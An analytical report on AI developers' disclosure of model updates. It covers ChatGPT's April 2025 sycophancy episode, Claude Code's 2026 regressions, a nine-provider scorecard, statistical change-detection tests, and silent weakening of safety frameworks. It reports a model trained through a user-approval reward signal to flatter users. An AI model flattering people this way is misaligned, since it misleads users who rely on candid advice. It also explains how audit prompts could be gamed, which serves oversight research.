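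OpenAI traced the problem to reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

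A modest change in the weight given to user ratings can change which answer scores higher. OpenAI gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they carry more than a third, the flattering answer scores higher (0.72 to 0.68 at 40%, for example), and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

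OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

### Why the tests missed it

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and also answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company had researchers studying emotional reliance but had not yet added their work to its launch checks. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

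OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update liked it. But the trial was a poor check for extra flattery, because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

The remaining check was testing by hand, in which some testers reported that the update "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Drawing on interviews with employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the newspaper is right, some of OpenAI's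 staff had identified the sycophancy before the company released the update.

OpenAI launched the update because users in its trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision would have looked better at the time, when a few people were uneasy but the numbers were consistently good. Those numbers were not neutral evidence, though, because users in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, and the product team already treated daily and weekly return as an important measure of success.

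By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The earlier version, from late March, had a milder form of the same problem. Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the March version was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. On 2 May, it described the restored version as having "more balanced responses", which was a fair comparison but would not have warned anyone that this version also flattered people.

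The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. It did not tie these cases to the April update, which lasted less than a week. But they show why a change in a chatbot's manner can affect safety as much as a change in its abilities.

### "Fairly subtle"

OpenAI said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle", and admitted that its release notes had too little information.

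OpenAI had advertised the update. On the day the rollout finished, Altman posted that it had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), which added that OpenAI had not yet shared an official change log. In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" and credited them with making the model more proactive and better at steering conversations. It left out the new reward signal and any possible drawback. In terms of this report's earlier model, *b* was positive for a better personality and negative for a greater tendency to flatter, and OpenAI described the change in a way that brought only the benefit.

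Changes in a model's manner are difficult to describe, even for a company that wants to be candid. In August 2024 OpenAI jokingly announced an update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and said that how to measure and communicate such changes was still a research problem. In January 2025, however, it was able to explain one such change, telling users that GPT-4o now used more emoji.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to include known limitations in the announcements. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch. Outsiders can check the first two promises against the release notes.

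### What OpenAI has announced since

OpenAI has announced many small changes since then. Ten days after making the promise, it listed an edit to GPT-4o's system instructions meant to make sure the model called the image generator when asked for a picture. In January 2026 it listed a system prompt change that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A developer could easily make changes like these without telling anyone.

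There have been at least two lapses. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses, but the notes contain no entry for the deployment. On 10 January 2026, it reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two settings, and accidentally did the same at a third setting. It listed these changes 25 days later, on 4 February, when it was restoring the third setting.

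OpenAI disclosed both lapses itself while reporting a correction. The notes would not show an update that OpenAI neither announced nor corrected, so there were at least two lapses.

OpenAI has done less well at disclosing known limitations. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could cause unexpected variations in pitch and, rarely, sounds resembling advertisements or background music. But for its updates to the Instant models in February, March and May 2026, it listed improvements and no limitations. On 3 March it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer caveats and have a better conversational flow. Thirteen days later it announced a fix for teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which it had not listed as a problem.

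On 29 October 2026, OpenAI addressed flattery again. It announced that it was updating GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter answers and "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notes. This entry was more precise than the one in April 2025. OpenAI said that the update was for people on the free and cheapest plans or not signed in. It also said that the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers would not change, so those subscribers could tell that their model had not received the fix.

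They would not have found the change to flattery in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a separate page that lists larger usage allowances on 29 October and account switching the next day. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT on 7 October, the page described interactive answers and faster starts but not a tendency to flatter, although OpenAI may not have noticed one by then.

OpenAI has therefore mostly kept its promise to announce updates, though with delays and omissions. It often describes a fault only when it announces the fix, which is much less useful to people who relied on the model in the meantime.

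### Three changes to Claude Code

Programmers use Claude Code to have Anthropic's models read files, run commands and edit code. The tool gives the model its instructions, sets its reasoning effort and controls how much of the earlier conversation it sees. In March and April 2026 Anthropic made three changes to the tool that led users to think the model itself had got worse. According to Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the underlying model snapshots had not changed, and software that called them directly through the API was unaffected. Claude Code users therefore could not have avoided the problem by choosing a fixed version of the model.

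| Change | In effect (2026) | Effect on quality, according to Anthropic | What users were told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence in tests | A release note and a message in the product |
| Clearing of old reasoning, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition, no figure | Nothing in the changelog |
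| Limit on the length of the model's text | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation | Nothing in the changelog |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the tool seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. It also used less of a subscriber's allowance. The release note, preserved in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explained how to change it. The note did not mention the drop in intelligence and named only Opus 4.6, whereas the postmortem lists Sonnet 4.6 as affected too.

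Some users missed the announcement. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, defended the new default. He said that a dialog had told users about it and let them opt out. One user replied that he had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic added more reminders, but most users stayed on medium effort. They may have been content with it or never noticed.

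Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. That day's entry in Claude Code's public changelog covers company accounts and people paying through the API or a cloud platform. It leaves out individual subscribers to the Max plan, whose default Anthropic had lowered in the March note.

On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to its reasons for an edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations to avoid reprocessing them, but drops them from the cache after a period of inactivity. When a programmer came back after more than an hour, the system would have to reprocess the whole conversation. Anthropic decided to save time and money by clearing old reasoning once, at that point.

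A bug made the tool keep clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but increasingly lost track of the reasons for its actions. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users used up their allowances unusually fast.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

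Users did not know about even the intended version of this change. Anthropic left it out of the 26 March changelog, which did list a new prompt encouraging people who had been away for 75 minutes to clear their conversation. On 10 April, Anthropic also left the fix out of a list that included dozens of other fixes.

On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. To restrain it, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between actions and normally 100 in a final response. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The changelog for 16 April lists more than 30 items, including a new way of naming plan files, but not the length limit.

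A programmer could hardly have measured a drop that small. If the tool's completion rate fell from 70% to 67%, they would need to compare about 3,800 tasks from before the change with a separate batch of 3,800 similar tasks from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

### Seven weeks of complaints

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. At first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

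Claude Code users tried to diagnose the problem themselves. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before editing it to editing first. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the symptoms she reported closely matched the three causes Anthropic identified, though the company's postmortem had not confirmed all her claims.

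The three causes may not explain every complaint. In April, Cherny replied to an analysis that found the depth of the model's reasoning had dropped 67% by late February, before any of the three took effect. He thought part of the drop was only apparent, because Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning and the analysis relied on stored transcripts. But he also pointed to adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how long to reason. In another exchange, he told a user that high effort had been on throughout their sessions, but that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. He suspected adaptive thinking and said the team was investigating. Anthropic does not list adaptive thinking as a cause in the postmortem.

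The postmortem came seven weeks after the first change. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, praised the postmortem's detail but said that developers most need information during an incident. He wanted companies to say they are investigating a problem even before they know its cause. Doing so would have saved some people from blaming their own code, but it would also produce false alarms, since a product with many users always has some who think it is getting worse.

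### Undisclosed and undetected changes

A change is undisclosed if the developer knows about it and does not report it, and undetected if the developer does not know it has made it. Often a company knows what it changed but not what effect the change had, as was the case when OpenAI changed its reward signal.

Boeing meant MCAS to push the nose down, deliberately made it stronger and decided how to describe it. By contrast, OpenAI did not set out to make ChatGPT flatter people, and Anthropic did not want Claude Code to lose track of its task. The earlier model's inequality assumes a company knows about a change and chooses whether to announce it, so it cannot explain silence about an effect nobody at the company had found.

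A closer parallel is how each company treated an early warning. A Boeing test pilot's slow response to MCAS and the unease of OpenAI's testers both stayed inside the companies. Boeing's warning was much more definite because it included a reaction time, while OpenAI's testers said that something felt wrong. The 2020 aircraft law covers failures that a maker "anticipates or has concluded". Under a similar rule, OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had done neither.

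A duty to announce changes would have helped more with some kinds of change than others. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort in Claude Code as a deliberate trade-off, so it could announce the change and did. A duty would have added something only if it had required Anthropic to disclose the loss of intelligence and name every affected model. It would have helped users of GPT-5.2 Thinking more, since they waited 25 days to learn that OpenAI had made a similar trade-off.

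ChatGPT's flattery and the damage from Claude Code's length limit were untested side effects. If Anthropic had had to announce the new line in the system prompt, a programmer who saw worse code on 17 April could have suspected it as the cause. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked for such notice, writing, "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed." An announcement about thumbs-up ratings would have helped ChatGPT's users less. A researcher might have seen the danger, but someone asking for advice about a business or a marriage probably would not have, and users discovered the flattery within days anyway.

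A duty to disclose only known effects would not have reliably covered either side effect. It could also reward developers for not testing, because a developer that never tests for flattery has no result to report. Requiring tests for particular behaviours would address this better, but only if someone had thought of the behaviour in advance.

Even a duty to disclose could not have made Anthropic report the caching bug on 26 March, because it had not yet detected the bug. But if Anthropic had announced that it intended to clear old reasoning, users could have connected the forgetting in their sessions with having taken a break, which might have shortened the search for the cause. Anthropic could also have told users about the bug as soon as it had fixed it, but it waited 13 days. The five-working-day deadline that US carmakers have for reporting safety defects would have given it until 17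 April.

Most of the remedies Anthropic promised are meant to catch problems earlier. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests, and riskier changes will reach users gradually. For disclosure, it pointed to a new account on X where it would explain product decisions, but it did not promise to announce every change to the system prompt.

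Anthropic's documentation for a later model discloses more. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the model's default effort is medium and lists four changes that can break existing software. It also warns that, unless developers adjust a setting, applications that show users the model's text between actions will stop showing text while the model works, without causing an error.

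## A survey of nine AI providers' disclosure of updates

OpenAI chose to explain publicly and in detail how ChatGPT came to flatter its users, and Anthropic did the same when Claude Code got worse. These two cases reveal little about how AI companies usually report updates. *Silent Updates*, published by Abraham and Bucknall in August 2026, compares nine companies on what they publish about changes to models already in use and whether an outsider could check any of it.

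### The scorecard

The nine companies, which all develop their own models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The survey also covers seven hosting services, which run models for customers, often the same model as a competitor: Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI, Replicate, AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex AI.

The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions for developers. Seven are about whether a published safety evaluation can be tied to a particular model, six about how the company retires old models, five about changelogs, and four about version names. The other seven cover differences between chatbot and API, reproducible output, and support for outside monitoring. Hosting services have four separate questions. The developers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44%.

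One person scored all the companies. An independent audit checked that the evidence supported the scores, but nobody else scored the companies from scratch, so it is unclear how often another rater would have disagreed. Companies got credit only for information an outsider could find, so a low score means that the information isn't public and doesn't show that the company did anything wrong.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
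|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety test results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 |
| Documents fixed versions that customers can choose | 5 |
| Documents behaviour changes in individual versions | 3 or 4 |
| Allows outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
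| States which snapshot an alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

The "3 or 4" comes from an inconsistency in the paper. Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine providers document behaviour changes, but the score they print beside that sentence is three. Both numbers are fewer than half. The paper's tables don't show which is correct, because the results overview omits this question and the company-by-company tables cover other questions.

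These rows are the closest to a direct test of the claim that AI developers advertise new capabilities and say less about other changes, and they roughly fit it. Eight of the nine providers keep release notes, most of which record new models and prices in some detail. Only two providers flag changes relevant to safety, such as a difference in what the model refuses.

The prices fit this explanation less well. Developers announce price rises even though they are bad news for customers, presumably because customers would notice them at once, as they would Fable 5's refusals. The scorecard also records only the kinds of change a company reports, not how many changes it leaves out. A developer that had never altered a model after release would have nothing to document, so it would lose the same points as one that altered its models every week without reporting it.

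Users of chatbots can find out even less than users of the API. Seven of the nine companies offer both, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot is behind the chatbot at a given moment. Only Mistral carries changes to its chatbot's models over into the changelog that developers read. (OpenAI does publish changes to ChatGPT's models, but on separate pages.)

### Matching a served model to its system card

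The last row of the table shows the paper's main finding. Abraham and Bucknall found no complete "chain of custody" at any of the nine providers. They borrow the term from criminal evidence to describe the link between the model a company tested and the model it serves. Their worked example is GPT-5, one of the best documented models in the sample.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 does not state which snapshot of the model produced its safety scores. The card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are labels for families of models that change over time, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A hospital using software built on GPT-5 therefore cannot tell from the card whether the scores apply to that software. It could guess that they came from the snapshot dated closest to the card, and might well be right.

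Even with the right snapshot, the hospital would have no public way to confirm that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt and the safety classifiers are the ones OpenAI tested. Each API response includes the name of the model that produced it, but OpenAI supplies that name. The hospital also couldn't tell which usage policy applied during the tests, because OpenAI writes its policies for the whole service and not for particular versions. It could try to rerun the tests itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict some kinds of benchmarking.

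Anthropic came closest to a complete chain. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. But for some dangerous capabilities, it reported the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but some of the scores therefore don't describe the released model. Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic partial credit for naming the snapshot, but they gave no provider credit for letting outsiders verify it.

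A model's behavior and availability can also depend on which service hosts it. Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together states the numerical precision at which it runs the model, which can affect the answers. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

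Replicate, one of the hosts, partly fixes this problem by identifying each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from the deployment's files that changes if any of them do. An evaluator who notes the code can call the same version later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but a hash is much better than a family label.

### Terms that restrict outside testing

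Independent researchers could fill some of these gaps by testing the models, but Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere explicitly forbids customers to use its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", even though it scored highest on transparency. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against using their models to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall included these because a company could plausibly interpret them to cover benchmarking.

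They cite Anthropic's decision in the summer of 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude as evidence that companies might do this, but the case is weaker than they suggest. As Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy*, Anthropic acted after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code to test GPT-5, and OpenAI replied that its access covered industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. But Anthropic said it would keep allowing OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The dispute was also between two direct competitors, so it is a poor guide to how either would treat a university.

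Academics do test these models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, made 248,400 paid API calls to models from five companies, and reports staying within the companies' published terms. The clauses may do more harm by making cautious researchers or a company's lawyers hesitate than by stopping anyone directly. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, open to people who publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

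### Changes behind a fixed name

Facchini's study is also some of the best evidence that a fixed version can change. In September 2025, Facchini had several models act as a venture capital investor and decide how much to put into a startup. The prompts differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. A year later, one of the models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name, so Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts again.

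The model still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk by about a fifth, from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.37. An advantage for founders with French names had disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed between the two dates by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. When Facchini repeated the experiment five weeks later, the elite-university effect was 0.38, so the model doesn't seem to vary that much on its own.

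The 2025 data are the weak point because Facchini's software did not store the model name that OpenAI returned that year, so the earlier model can be identified only from the code that sent the requests. No one outside OpenAI can tell whether it swapped the model or changed something around it. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that this can alter the same model's output. Anthropic documented one such case on 1 July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights.

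In the contracts Facchini read, no company promises a stable model or notice of changes to it. The companies do promise notice before retiring a model, but in documentation they can edit at any time. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promise with practice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice after promising six in their own policies.

### How outsiders can detect a change

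A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a different answer doesn't prove that anything has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes the usual approach, which is to collect many answers from each of two sources and test whether they could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The sources can be two companies serving a model under the same name, or one company on two dates.

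Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a cheap version of this to check resellers, which have an incentive to sell access to an expensive model and secretly serve a cheaper one. They repeatedly tell the model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models' choices are skewed in odd but fairly consistent ways, which serve as a fingerprint. The test compares new answers with a stored set, so it works just as well for checking whether a model has changed over time.

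For each question, they count how often each option came up and compute Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

*O* is the number of times an option was chosen in one sample, and *E* is the number expected if both samples came from the same distribution. The sum runs over every option in both samples.

Here is an invented example. A researcher asks a model 100 times in March to pick a colour, and again 100 times in April.

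| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| April | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Expected in each month | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The expected numbers are the averages of the two months. Red and blue are each off by 10 in both months, and each of these four differences adds 10²/40 = 2.5. Green adds nothing, so χ² is 10. With three options, an unchanged model would produce a value at least that high only about 0.7% of the time, so the researcher can be fairly confident that something has changed.

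If the researcher had asked only 50 times a month and got the same proportions, χ² would have been 5. An unchanged model produces a value at least that high about 8% of the time, so the researcher would not have detected the shift in preferences by the usual 5% standard.

Miao and colleagues ask five such questions and merge the five p-values with a formula that lets one strong result stand out. If the colour question gave 0.7% and the other four gave an uninformative 50% each, the combined figure would be about 3.4%, which is under the 5% threshold, whereas a plain average would be 40%.

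The researchers tested the method on its original task by passing off each of 16 models as each of the others, with 250 requests per check. For the four models they studied most closely, it gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

### False alarms and missed changes

With a 5% threshold, one in twenty checks of an unchanged model will raise a false alarm. Daily checks would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so monitoring needs a stricter threshold or a rule that a change must last before it counts.

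A test can also flag real differences that don't matter to the tester. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its settings in 26 ways. Even a bland system prompt sometimes triggered an alarm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of checks under each of the minor changes, but some of these changes often triggered alarms for the other three models. A customer who suspects a reseller of swapping models would consider these false alarms, while someone looking for silent updates would consider them correct detections.

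The test also missed some big changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek Flash passed every time under a few of the alterations that the researchers classed as large. A pass therefore doesn't show that a model is unchanged. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) noted the same limit in *Real Money, Fake Models*, where they applied Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test to unofficial resellers.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused a change or how much it matters. A model that has started choosing blue over red may also have started flattering its users, or it may be running on different chips.

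*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes an even cheaper way to monitor models continuously. The method uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model starts its answer to most prompts with the same word every time, but on these it keeps alternating between the two. A tiny change to the model usually makes it give only one of them from then on. In lab tests, the method often detected a single step of extra training.

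The method can produce false alarms. If an unchanged model is equally likely to answer with either of two words, three answers will all match a quarter of the time, which looks just like a change. With ten answers, that falls to about 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues took only three answers per prompt each day to save money, but they used up to five prompts for each service and counted a change only if the pattern held for at least four days before and four days after.

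Researchers monitored 53 services, mostly cheap ones, for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for a small Mistral model now went to a different, larger one. Two others may have been similar swaps of a DeepSeek model. The other five have no known explanation. Eight in 53 is a lot for three weeks, though the sample is weak evidence about the leading developers' flagship models, which were mostly too expensive to include.

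Changes that affect only some requests are harder to find. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks. At the worst point they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so most of the answers in a tester's sample would have been normal. An update during sampling dilutes the evidence in the same way. *You've Changed* (2025) examined this problem by mixing the output of two models in different proportions.

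### Three triggers for disclosure

Outside testing can show that something changed, but only the developer knows what. Laws and codes on AI require developers to act on a "material change" or "substantial modification". Abraham and Bucknall object that these terms rarely come with a threshold. The European Commission has given a rough threshold based on the computing power used to modify a model. This works for retraining but not for an edit to a system prompt, which requires no training.

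They propose three triggers instead, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability.** The model's score on a set of benchmarks moves by more than a fixed amount, its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or it gains a dangerous ability it did not have before. The developer has to repeat the full safety evaluation required by the EU's AI Act.
- **Drift.** The model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a fixed amount, whatever the reason. The developer has to update its documentation.
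- **Component.** The developer changes a part of the system around the model, such as the system prompt, a safety classifier, the routing of requests or the amount of computing it spends on an answer. The developer has to log the change publicly within a set time.

The first two depend on what a change does, as do the main duties in the 2020 aircraft law. The third depends on what the developer changed, so it applies even if nobody has measured an effect.

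If a developer adds a line to its chatbot's system prompt asking for shorter answers, much as Anthropic did with Claude Code, the component trigger applies at once. The drift trigger probably does too, because the answers to the test prompts will look different. Whether the capability trigger applies depends on the threshold. The 3% drop that Anthropic found would count under a 2% threshold but not a 5% one, and only if the set included the evaluation that showed it.

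Now suppose the new line asks the chatbot to be more encouraging. The component trigger applies again, but the other two might not. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, includes a simple measure of drift that shows why:

*D* = Pr[*old*(*x*) ≠ *new*(*x*)]

*D* is the chance that the old and new versions handle a request *x* differently, for instance because one answers it and the other refuses. If 30 out of 1,000 test requests switch between being answered and being refused, *D* is 3%. But if one version praises a bad business plan and the other criticises it, both have answered the request, so *D* would be zero. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content of answers as well. Abraham and Bucknall suggest comparing the texts numerically, which might pick up a warmer tone, but separating that from harmless rewording would take a well-chosen threshold.

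Disclosure of this edit could consist of one line in a log. An entry such as "Improved tone" might satisfy the rule without warning anyone. The log would be far more useful if it had to include the wording that changed.

The component trigger also lists only the parts around the model and does not mention retraining the model itself, which is how ChatGPT came to flatter people in April 2025. An update like that would have to fall under one of the other two triggers.

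Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object to the scheme's cost, the extra exposure to audits and the loss of the freedom that silent updates give them. Over-reporting is a risk, as it is under the aircraft law, but a trivial edit would only create a log entry.

### Tuning to the measured prompts

Abraham and Bucknall concede that if a law set thresholds on a fixed set of prompts, developers could adjust each update until it passed on those prompts and let the model change everywhere else. They suggest changing the prompts regularly, or letting approved outsiders keep some of the prompts secret, and think that either would reduce the problem without removing it.

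A rough calculation shows how much secret prompts would help. Suppose an update changes the outcome of 10% of ordinary requests, but the developer has tuned it to affect only 2% of the official prompts. An auditor with 200 secret prompts, typical of ordinary use, would expect about 20 changed outcomes. If the true rate were 2%, the auditor would expect about four, and getting 20 by chance would be almost impossible. So even a small secret set would expose crude tuning. *RADE* likewise recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one.

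An auditor needs answers from both before and after the update. If the old version has been withdrawn, the auditor must already have put the secret questions to it through the developer's API, which reveals them to the developer. A dishonest company could then recognise the questions the second time and send them to the old model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues, in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), therefore want audit prompts that look like ordinary traffic, which repeated requests to pick a colour do not. It would be simpler to make developers keep the old version available for a few weeks after each update, so that auditors could put new questions to both versions.

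Developers could also avoid a threshold without any tuning by splitting a large change into small ones. With a drift threshold of 3%, ten updates that each change 2% of outcomes would all fall below it, but together they could change as many as 20%. Comparing each update with the last fully documented version, and not just with the version just before it, would prevent this.

A developer can't evade the component trigger by tuning, because the trigger involves no test prompts. It could evade the trigger only by leaving a change out of the log, and outsiders would have some chance of noticing, since a test that costs a few cents can detect even a bland new system prompt. They couldn't prove what had changed, but they could ask why the log had no entry for that week.

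## How AI developers report changes to their own safety frameworks

AI developers revise their safety frameworks, which contain their promises about severe risks, as well as their models. Outsiders can catch changes to a framework more easily than changes to a model, because the old and new versions of the text are usually both public. But comparing them takes patience, and most readers probably rely on what the developer publishes about the revision.

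While Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) were scoring twelve companies' frameworks for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs and weakened some commitments without clear justification. xAI had written in February 2025 what it "would" do, but by August it had made several of those commitments discretionary. The researchers acknowledged that a company may have learned that a commitment was badly calibrated, or may have changed only its public text and not its practice. Outsiders could hardly tell whether either had happened without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

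In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much developers leave out when they explain a revision.

### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and everything the developers had published to explain their revisions. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver.

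The study defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the newer version as additions. The comparison produced 710 entries.

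A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act, including any third party
- how strongly it binds the developer
- what the developer will disclose
- what the developer must do after a given result

Rewording a commitment without changing its strength does not count. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

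For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn by reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement post.

| Code | What a reader of the account learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta listed a change for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
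| Partially announced | Which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how | Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" when it moved from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve |
| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI replaced a commitment to "enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause on outside testing |

### The silent revision rate

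Let *M* be the number of material changes, *S* the number that were silent and *P* the number that were partially announced. The silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Eight of the twelve revisions came with the developer's account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. Someone who relied on the developers' accounts would have learned what happened to a commitment in only 140 cases, or 36%.

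These rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. In June 2026, for example, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest on a test called MASK and adopted general criteria instead. The four revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting them all as silent would raise the two rates to 71% and 43%.

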